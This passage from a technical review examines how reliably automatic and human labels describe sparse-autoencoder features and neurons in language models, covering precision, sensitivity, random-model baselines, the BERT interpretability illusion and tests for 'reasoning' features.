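One example is a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about "2001". GPT-4 scored labels on only ten passages, the five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. The five strongest all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The error can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001".

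If a share *p* of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

For *p* = 0.1%, this is about 0.5%, so the wrong label can get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time. An even chance of finding a passage with "2001" would require about 693 random passages. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing test words from the label itself, so that about half of them should be "2001".

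A larger test on random text can still miss errors. Quirke and colleagues tested each feature's label on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not. One feature's label, which began "The verb 'search' or its variants", got a perfect score. But the feature did not fire on one occurrence of "Search" in a list of book titles, which was one of its activating examples.

The same arithmetic suggests a problem for labels that cover several languages, though this is an inference, because Huang and colleagues tested only English. Suppose a feature labeled "plural nouns in any language" fires on plural nouns in English, Spanish and French but not in Turkish. If 0.1% of the passages in a corpus are Turkish, five random passages will include a Turkish one about 0.5% of the time, so the error will almost never affect the score. A 0.1% share is realistic for a mostly English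 corpus, since Arabic script was about as rare in the text that Bricken and colleagues used.

Reading activating examples would not reveal this error either. Suppose instead that the feature does fire in Turkish, but on something other than plurals. If one in 1,000 of its firings is Turkish, a reader who looks at 20 random examples has about a 2% chance of seeing one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which introduces a method for giving a feature several labels, acknowledges that labels based on the strongest examples depend on the corpus and may leave out patterns that are rare or absent in it. Its experiments mostly used English text.

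Testing a list of Turkish plurals would reveal either error quickly, however rare Turkish is in the corpus.

### Where "all and only" may be too strict

Some concepts have no sharp boundary. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues ask whether that label covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Grammatical concepts are more precise, but they have unclear cases too. "Scissors" is grammatically plural even when it refers to one object. Arabic has a separate dual form for exactly two things, which Universal Dependencies labels as dual, not plural. If a plural feature fires on Arabic duals, it is wrong under that scheme but not if "plural" means "more than one". Researchers can settle such cases either way, as long as they do so before looking at where the feature fires.

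The definition covers only whether a feature fires, but features also fire at different strengths. If the *-s* feature reached a value of at least 4 on nouns such as "cats" but only about 1 on verbs such as "runs", counting only values above 2 would remove the false alarms and raise its precision to 100%. Any figure for precision or sensitivity therefore needs a threshold. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) holds that even a feature that fires if and only if a concept is present is not fully understood until someone explains why its strength varies or shows that the variation does not matter.

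Activation strength often seems to matter. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations extend to other voyages and to steam engines. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this more systematically in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They gave a language model five passages that all activated the same feature, four from one tenth of its activation range and one from another tenth, and asked which was the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

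When the four examples came from the strongest tenth of activations and the odd one from the weakest, the model was right 51% of the time. If features were either on or off, each with one meaning, accuracy should have been near 20%. When the four were weak and the odd one strong, accuracy fell to about 13%. If features measured something by degrees, the task should have been about equally hard in both directions. Many features therefore don't seem to fit either description.

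Quirke and colleagues tried to remove the problem by training features that could only be 0 or 1. On average, labels predicted these features better than ordinary ones. But the reconstructions got worse, and more features fired extremely often without any recognizable meaning, one of them on more than half of all tokens. Once the researchers accounted for firing frequency, ordinary features scored slightly better. Quirke and colleagues suggest that mixed meanings may be impossible to eliminate from a model's activity.

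A feature with two meanings can have perfect sensitivity for both and still not meet the definition. If it fires on every plural noun and every numeral, its precision for either one is low, although the model may be able to distinguish the two from context. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* looks for such cases by sorting a feature's strongly activating texts into five groups and labeling each group separately. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic, the labels included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

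The SAE features in that study got more consistent sets of labels, but the labels were not accurate. For features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, even the best of the five labels averaged only 0.54 at separating matching text from other text, where 0.5 is chance. The average for the GPT-2 XL neurons was 0.85.

The label for a feature has to be much shorter than the complete list of things on which the feature fires, and it has to help predict new cases. These conditions are needed because a label can join several meanings with "or", as in "plural nouns or numerals". Without them, every feature would track a concept, since the complete list would count as a label.

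The strict definition also doesn't allow for mistakes. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) points out that a piece of rope can trigger a person's mental representation of a snake, which is still a representation of snakes. Harding even requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, although *Representation in large language models* rejects that requirement. A feature that sometimes fired on "news" could likewise still be a plural feature.

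But if we can excuse every false alarm as a mistake, we can also excuse the *-s* feature's response to "runs" and say that it tracks plurals. It helps to check whether the errors follow a rule. A feature that misses a few scattered plurals may just be an imperfect plural feature, but a feature that misses every plural without an *-s* and fires on every verb ending in *-s* is better described as a feature for the ending. Similarly, a rule about the word "on" explained both kinds of error in the "days of the week" neuron.

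### Features without a name

Every test so far has started from a label, but a feature may have a consistent meaning that no short label captures. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that machines have different concepts from people, and that people will need new words for some of them. They cite a study of the chess program AlphaZero, in which researchers extracted concepts new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters.

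The same argument applies to concepts that look familiar. An OpenAI team found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity matched human judgments of positive and negative text reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from human sentiment. They hope such names would counter people's tendency to find human concepts wherever they look for them.

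Paulo and Belrose do not require a feature's meaning to be put into words. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell text that activates it from text that does not. People can often do this after seeing a few examples, without writing a label. This is a reasonable standard for whether a feature is understandable, but it does not establish whether the feature represents plural number or past tense. Those are human concepts, and testing whether a feature represents one requires a definition that does not come from the feature's own examples.

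## Why activating examples can look coherent when no single concept is there

The sentences that most strongly activate a neuron can share an obvious theme even if the neuron has no single meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this with neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. They collected its top sentences from each of three sources. The ones from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The ones from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. The ones from novels described people taking something out, such as a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who read only one of these lists could have felt sure of a meaning that didn't fit the other two.

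### Patterns in random directions

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections of English text with about 625,000 sentences: the Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and the novels. They represented each sentence as a BERT vector of 768 numbers, where each position is a neuron. For comparison, they used random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 positions that nobody would expect to stand for anything in particular.

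Two people read each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or a random draw. A pattern was any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

| Ten sentences shown | Number | Both readers found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
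| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Their patterns covered 6.9 of the ten sentences on average, compared with 6.8 for neurons and 5.1 for random draws. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences was therefore no evidence that the neuron was a special unit of the model. The patterns also depended on the text, since each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. However, the samples were small, and the results were weaker for the novels, where only three of six neurons and two of six random directions had agreed patterns.

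The random draws show the risk of relying on one reader. Both readers found a pattern in 4 of the 29 sets, and only one did in another 11. On average, each reader therefore found a pattern in about (2 × 4 + 11) / (2 × 29), or 33%, of sets that had nothing to do with any neuron.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the text collections, the geometry of BERT's vectors and the readers.

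A map illustrates the first two causes. Suppose eight of the ten northernmost restaurants in a city are noodle bars, because a street of noodle bars happens to lie at the northern edge. The list of ten has a clear theme, but going north does not generally lead to more noodle bars, and in another city the ten northernmost restaurants might be steakhouses. In this analogy, the cities are text collections, north is a neuron, and the street is a cluster of similar sentences.

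The paper distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

| Kind of concept | Definition | Equivalent on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The concept becomes more common along a direction, from any starting point | Winters get colder toward the north in every city |
| Dataset-level | The same, but only in the region where one collection's sentences lie | Rents rise toward the north in one city only |
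| Local | Sentences with the concept form a cluster, but no direction leads toward it in general | A street of noodle bars |

Only a global concept justifies a label for the whole neuron, but the top-activating sentences can look equally coherent in all three cases.

The four collections lay in different regions, since a simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which one a sentence came from. To test for clusters, the researchers compared how close the top sentences were to each other with how close they were to their nearest neighbors in the full space. The two sets of distances overlapped more when readers had found a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they had not (0.010). Both scores are low, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. This method alone cannot distinguish a local concept from a global one, but a global concept cannot explain a pattern that changed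 from one collection to the next.

Unusual sentences made the top-ten lists more alike. The 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons. But the illusion remained when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or even 10%.

BERT also has some global directions. The researchers checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In any one collection, this held for 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than expected by chance.

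In the same counts, trends recurred more often when the texts were similar. About 47% of the steady trends in the smaller Wikipedia set also appeared, in the same direction, in the other Wikipedia set, compared with 28% in the Quora questions and 26% in the novels.

The remaining cause is that the readers differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. One of the six found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, while another found 1.6. These results don't show whether people agree more about SAE features.

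### Why sparse features might do better

The BERT results may not apply to SAE features, because researchers built SAEs to separate the mixtures that make neurons hard to read. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so it always has ten top sentences, while a sparse feature is zero on almost all text. The readers in the BERT study also saw whole sentences without highlights, which made it easier to invent a pattern.

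In blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues, features scored much higher than neurons, which supports this reply. But coherent features could still reflect the text more than the model, because words recur in text and related words appear together. One way to check is to apply the same procedure to an untrained model.

### Features from untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used the trained models and three kinds of random ones. The first was the model before training, the second had random parameters with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third was similar to the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that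 represent each token at the input. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so even the same word had a different vector each time.

A language model labeled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing, the test based on highlighted words. For the largest Pythia model, labels for the trained and random versions scored about equally well, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower.

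Part of the explanation is that a random network scrambles information about words without destroying it. Suppose an activation vector is **x** = D**z**, where **z** is a sparse list of what is present in the text and the columns of D are the corresponding directions. If an untrained layer multiplies **x** by a random matrix W, the result is

$$W\mathbf{x} = W(D\mathbf{z}) = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

The directions are now the columns of WD, but the list **z** is the same. An SAE may therefore be able to recover **z** even though the layer has learned nothing. Real layers also contain steps other than matrix multiplication. In simulations, Heap and colleagues found that sparse structure seemed to survive these steps, and that random networks might add more of it. They leave open which effect matters more.

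The features themselves were mostly simple. These three come from random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model:

| What the feature fires on | Where it appears | Gist of the automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| "trainers" | Tennis club staff, medical simulators, running shoes | People who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations |
| "Stark" | Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions, Tony Stark | People or entities with authority over something |
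| "lat" | latimes.com, "superlativeness", Dovlatov | Nouns or adjectives in various contexts |

Each feature fires on a single token, but the labeling model described a broader concept that was not there. A person looking at the highlights would probably notice the repeated letters and label the feature more accurately. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its features fired on one token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could not make much sense of the others.

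The main reason not to read too much into the scores is that a feature for one token is easy to label and predict, so a random model can score well without having anything like the abstract features of a trained one. A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, reports a similar view among interpretability researchers, that the results are valid but partly due to the scoring method.

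Heap and colleagues agree that the features differ, and they measured the difference using entropy. If *p*ₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top examples, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Some trained features had both high entropy and accurate labels, whereas labels in the random models tended to be less accurate at higher entropy. A later study of 3.5 million features in five trained models, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026), found that single-token features are concentrated in the earliest layer, so they should be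 less of a concern in a middle layer, where Brinkmann and colleagues worked.

For grammatical features, the variety of words in the examples is more informative than their consistency. An untrained model would not be expected to represent English "students" and German *Frauen* ("women") similarly, so the plural feature in the 23-language study is hard to explain as a single-token feature. But models often split words into pieces, and if the plural *-s* is a separate token, a feature for that token would look multilingual and could also appear in an untrained model.

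*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compared trained and untrained versions of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on several measures. Features from the trained model got only slightly higher auto-interpretation scores. The gap was clearer when probing for known properties of a text, such as its language or the profession of the person described. Probes that used the whole activation vector were right 94% of the time with the trained model and 84% with the untrained one. The trained model was also well ahead when probes could use only a few SAE features. The untrained model's features did about as well as, or worse than, individual numbers from its activation vector.

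So training does produce features that correspond better to known concepts, but auto-interpretation scores barely reflect the improvement. Karvonen and colleagues caution that they designed their tests to compare SAEs on the same model, and that one of the tests favored the untrained model. They also scored labels by detection, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from fuzzing.

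### SAEs with random parts

Another approach keeps the trained language model and randomizes part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes the feature values, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest. They also tried a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These are their results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

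| SAE | Share of variance reconstructed | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 in the probing test. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

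The researchers also had a language model label 200 features from each SAE and predict which passages would activate them. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They conclude that such scores cannot prove that an SAE has found meaningful features, but they call this a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

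The soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If **r** is the random start and **t** is a useful direction perpendicular to it, training can move the feature to

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}$$

This satisfies the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with **t**. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a given true feature exactly, but it can get close enough to be useful.

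SAEs with frozen or soft-frozen decoders still have fully trained encoders. The encoder determines which text activates a feature, so the examples for these features could well be coherent for legitimate reasons.

The frozen encoder is a better test because each feature responds to a random direction, and training sets only the feature's threshold and its effect on the reconstruction. This setup is similar to the random directions in BERT. About 30% of the frozen-encoder features had labels that predicted their firing with more than 70% accuracy. Most random directions did not pass as interpretable, but enough did that a few convincing features are poor evidence about the whole dictionary. Some of the best-scoring features from the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs had labels as specific as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

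The paper's claim that its baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is also somewhat generous. In tests with three training runs each, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the random variants in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing. But some of the margins were small. In layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the layer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, one type of fully trained SAE scored 0.77 in single-feature probing and its best random variant 0.75.

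Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary can inflate probing scores, since some of its features will correlate with any given concept by chance. Picking the most readable feature for a concept by eye has the same problem. A fair comparison for that feature is the best candidate from a dictionary with random parts, not a typical random feature.

The dictionary also depends on chance in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Two of these SAEs, each with about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. A feature that appears in many training runs is more likely to reflect the model than one that appears once, though structure in the text could also make a feature recur.

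Artificial data allows a more direct check because the researchers know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones. If SAEs trained on language models behave similarly, concepts that occur mainly in languages rare in the training text are among those most likely to be missing or mixed with others.

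Measures that start from known concepts seem to separate trained from random features better than measures of coherence do. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested this with image models by replacing trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations. Scores based on matching features to concepts that people had marked in the images dropped sharply, while scores meant to measure whether each feature has a single meaning did not reliably separate the trained SAEs from the replacements.

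### From one language to another

None of these studies tested whether a feature keeps its meaning across languages, so what follows is an untested argument. A corpus in one language covers a narrow range of text, as a corpus of novels or Quora questions does. A feature can therefore have consistent examples throughout an English corpus but respond to something else in Turkish.

The evidence from BERT makes this plausible. Trends in one Wikipedia set carried over to novels about half as often as to the other Wikipedia set, although all three sets were in English. Turkish text differs from English in vocabulary, grammar and subject matter, so trends may carry over to it even less often. BERT also seems to have grouped foreign text together. People looking for patterns in the novels listed "Spanish", "French or Spanish" and "Non-English", so the sentences in a list can share a language as their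 theme.

Grammar might be safer for two reasons. First, a multilingual model may place sentences with the same meaning close together whatever their language, in which case English and Turkish would not be separate slices. Brinkmann and colleagues found overlap between languages, which suggests at least some sharing of this kind. Second, the tokens with the most consistent trends across all four BERT collections included very common words such as "can", "is" and "are". Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as a hint that BERT represents pervasive things, such as pronouns and common verbs, with global directions. Number and tense are similarly pervasive, unlike songs and dated events.

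An experiment could show the argument is wrong. Researchers would label features using one English collection, then draw top examples separately from a second English collection and from collections in Turkish, Korean and Arabic. Fluent readers who had not seen the labels would describe the patterns in these examples. If the labeled pattern appeared as often in the other languages as in the second English collection, changing the language would disrupt it no more than changing the English source. Some researchers have run more controlled tests, which keep a text's meaning fixed and change only its language or script.

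## Features that fire without the concept or miss it

Even when a feature's examples share a real pattern, the feature may not track the concept a reader sees in them. It may fire on text without the concept, which lowers its precision, or fail to fire on text that contains it, which lowers its sensitivity. Researchers have built tests for both errors, mostly using English text.

### Why a sparsity penalty favors a cue

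When language models work through a problem step by step, they often write phrases such as "wait", "let's" and "first, I need to". Several research groups looked for "reasoning features" by keeping features that fired more strongly on such text than on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) objected in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that a feature for the word "wait" would pass this test as easily as a feature for reasoning.

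They also gave a mathematical reason to expect the feature for the word. In their simplified model, the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

**v**₁ is the direction of a cue, such as "wait", that always has strength *a*. The vector **g** represents what varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. It points in a random direction within a space of *k* − 1 dimensions, and *b* scales it. Since **g** has a length of about one, the component of *b***g** along any single dimension is typically about *b*/√(*k* − 1).

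Suppose the SAE already has a feature for the cue and one for each of the other dimensions, all perpendicular to each other. With a sparsity penalty of strength λ, the best feature values **z** are those that minimize

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - W\mathbf{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where the columns of *W* are the feature directions. Because the directions are perpendicular, each value has a separate solution. If **h** has a component of size *x* along a direction, the best value has size *x* − λ/2, or zero if *x* is smaller than λ/2. The penalty therefore takes λ/2 from every direction in use. A strong cue loses little, but content that is spread over many dimensions can have nearly all its components below the threshold. Theorem 3.1 in the paper limits how much of the varied content survives on average:

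$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

As *k* grows, so does *u*, and the limit shrinks exponentially.

For example, let *a* and *b* both be 1 and λ be 0.2, so that the threshold is 0.1. The cue gets a value of 0.9, which preserves 81% of its squared length. The exact formula behind the theorem gives these figures for the varied content:

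| Dimensions of varied content | Typical component | Share of squared length that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.02% |

Ma and colleagues offer this as motivation for their experiments, since it does not describe how an SAE learns its directions. It also applies only partly to grammar. Reasoning can take countless forms, but a model might represent plural number along one or a few directions, in which case the sparsity penalty would not particularly favor discarding it.

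### Inserting words and building counterexamples

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, stay inactive on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, and keep firing when someone rewords a piece of reasoning without changing its logic.

They looked for such features in 22 configurations that differed in language model, layer, reasoning texts or feature-ranking method. In nearly every configuration, they began with the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of ordinary text. They tried eight ways to insert them, such as putting three words at the start or adding a short phrase in the middle, and kept the result with the largest effect.

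They measured the effect by Cohen's *d*, the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation. A feature counted as sensitive to the inserted words if *d* was at least 0.2 and the rise was statistically significant. In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates met both conditions. The abstract gives that range for all 22 configurations, but the share fell to 43% in some of the six with other models and reached 95% and 96% in the two with other ranking methods.

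A *d* of 0.2 is a small effect. Two bell curves that far apart still overlap by about 92%, so many of these features responded only slightly to the words. At the paper's stricter threshold of 0.8, the share was 23% to 66% in the main configurations and at most 8% in the older Gemma-2 models. Ma and colleagues also compared the altered passages with the originals, not with passages containing unrelated insertions, so some of the rise could come from interrupting the text, whatever words were inserted.

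Even in the main configuration with the fewest sensitive features, inserting a few words raised average activation from 417 to 550, almost the same as the 558 for real reasoning.

Some features did not respond to inserted words, perhaps because they depended on a longer pattern. For up to 20 of these in each configuration, Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. Gemini was given the feature's top words and strongest examples and guessed what the feature detected. It then wrote texts that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases of the original reasoning that left out the pattern.

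A text without the concept counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature above half of its highest value on reasoning text. A text with the concept counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B fired on the word "I" in "First, I need to". Its strongest examples looked like careful analysis because they came from passages about the capabilities of AI and the precision of search queries, but it also fired when the writer needed to core an apple or find a suitcase at the airport. It did not fire when Gemini reworded the passage about search queries to begin "The starting point is determining the main issue".

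None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations met the criteria, nor did any of the 126 tested in the others. When the researchers amplified three candidate features in Gemma-3-12B, its accuracy on a math exam and a science exam stayed the same or fell. They do not treat this as a reliable test, because simple changes to a model's wording can affect its scores without changing how it reasons.

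### Whether the criteria are too strict

A search for counterexamples does not measure how often a feature fails. A feature that misses only one paraphrase in ten has an 89% chance of missing at least three out of 50, so a fairly good reasoning feature could fail this test if the search went on long enough.

Most searches were much shorter, however. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and about three quarters of these needed at most two rounds, or ten texts of each kind. A feature that missed one paraphrase in ten would have only a 7% chance of missing at least three out of ten. The failures were therefore probably common, at least on texts that Gemini wrote to cause them, though ordinary text might cause fewer.

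Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One text that was supposed to contain no reasoning describes how to pack fragile china step by step, which some people would call simple reasoning. Another text, supposedly a paraphrase of a reasoning passage, only lists ways in which healthcare benefits from machine learning, so a real reasoning feature might not fire on it. Gemini also made the final judgment on each feature, so it could make the same doubtful judgment twice.

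"Reasoning" may be too broad a concept for one feature. For the Gemma-3 models, Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 features from a set of math problems with the top 100 from general questions and found only 11 to 32 in common. They acknowledge that their results concern single features chosen by contrast. A model might still spread information about reasoning over many features, or have features that respond partly to cue words and partly to reasoning.

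Later work suggests that the type of SAE matters too. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that track narrower kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, in which a writer abandons one plan for another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" has the word but no backtracking. Ordinary SAEs encode one token at a time, but Wang and colleagues also trained SAEs on the average activation vector of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens.

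After the cue words were removed from backtracking passages, the best feature from one of these chunk-level SAEs still detected 66% of the passages, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. So an SAE feature can respond to backtracking expressed in different words, although this one missed about a third of the cases. Chunk-level SAEs are less suitable for grammar, because an average over 32 or more tokens does not show which noun is plural.

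Features for grammar also need a different version of the paraphrase test. "All the dogs are barking" and "Every dog is barking" mean nearly the same thing, but only the first has a plural noun, so a good plural feature should fire on "dogs" and not on "dog". A fair test would keep the grammar and change the words, such as replacing "dogs" with "mice".

### Misses that examples cannot reveal

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that was automatically labeled "third-person singular verbs" but fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples all fit the label because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb. The mistake appears only with other verbs of this kind, such as "walks" and "sings", on which the feature does not fire, so sample texts based on the label failed to activate it.

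Activating examples never include the misses, so a feature that fires on every past-tense verb could look the same as one that fires on an arbitrary tenth of them. To find the misses, researchers need text that contains the concept, chosen without looking at whether the feature fires on it.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, produced such text with a language model. Their method has four steps:

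1. Collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires, ten of them the strongest and five sampled with a preference for higher activations. Each includes ten tokens on either side of the firing token.
2. Give the passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the firing words marked, and have it write ten new ones that share what the examples have in common.
3. Run the original model on the new passages and record whether the feature fires.
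4. Divide the number of new passages that activate the feature by the total. This is its sensitivity score.

The method does not use a label. In early trials, adding automatic labels made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise. Without a label, the score measures how reliably a feature fires on text like its own examples, which is easier than firing on every instance of a concept. The "Hates" feature would probably score well, because GPT-4.1-mini would write more film titles containing "Hates". A plural feature with only English examples would be tested only on English text.

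Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Among the features they tested, 1,347 had an auto-interpretation score of at least 0.9, meaning their labels predicted well when they fired. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

That is 6% and 2%, so most of the readable features fired reliably on similar text. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. With only ten passages, a feature that fires on 70% of suitable passages has about a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, but only about a 0.2% chance of scoring 0.2 or less, so chance is unlikely to explain the lowest scores. Eight of the readable features scored zero. For three of these, Tian and colleagues suspect that the new passages began too abruptly with the words meant to activate the feature.

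### A blinded check of the failed passages

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable passages. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with the examples of highly readable features. The raters, who included at least one of the authors, did not know where each text came from.

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New passage that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
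| Real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| Passage written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Only one of the 62 failed passages was "unrelated". The comparison is rough because it has only 24 real examples, but it suggests that most of the failures came from the features rather than poor writing.

Even with a feature's examples in front of them, the raters saw little difference between text that activated it and text that did not. The feature may have depended on something too subtle for them to notice, or it may have missed some cases arbitrarily. Either way, manually inspecting the examples did not enable them to predict which text would fail to activate it.

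### Which features the test left out

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity only for features that had at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens of text and that activated on at least 90% of the shortened passages on their own. Without the second rule, a feature that depends on a distant word might seem insensitive because it fails to activate on a short passage that lacks the necessary context. That rule excluded 51% of features in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million.

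These exclusions suggest that short excerpts often leave out part of what activates a feature. For most features in the largest dictionaries, more than a tenth of the excerpts were too short to activate the feature.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules favor common and simple features. Features for less common languages would often fail the first rule. If Turkish makes up 0.1% of the text, 2 million tokens include only 2,000 Turkish ones. A feature that fires on one Turkish token in 200 would have about ten examples, too few to stay in the study.

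### Larger dictionaries

Among the remaining features, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues saw a similar decline with size in seven types of SAE trained on two language models. The decline in the larger SAEs persisted when they adjusted for how often features fired and when they changed the 90% cutoff.

The cause may not be size alone. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs, which allow at most *k* features to be active at once. They measured how often a feature that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it. In GPT-2, they varied the size of the dictionary and the value of *k* separately, and looked at features that fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs:

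| Change | Average sensitivity of rarer features |
|---|---|
| Dictionary grows from 3,072 to 12,288 features | 0.575 to 0.570 |
| *k* rises from 32 to 128 | 0.645 to 0.497 |

Dictionary size made almost no difference, but a higher *k* made these features much less reliable. Tian and colleagues found roughly the opposite, with higher sensitivity in SAEs that had more active features. The studies used different tests, and the second result concerns only rarer features in one type of SAE, so neither pattern is likely to hold everywhere.

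The TopK results show one way a feature can stop counting as active for reasons unrelated to meaning. In one case, a feature ranked last of the 128 allowed on a sentence. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it dropped to rank 155 and was no longer active. Lists of activating examples usually omit these rankings, so a reader would not know that the feature had barely made the cutoff. Such a loss is not always an error, because some features may correctly represent wording that the paraphrase changed.

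### Feature absorption

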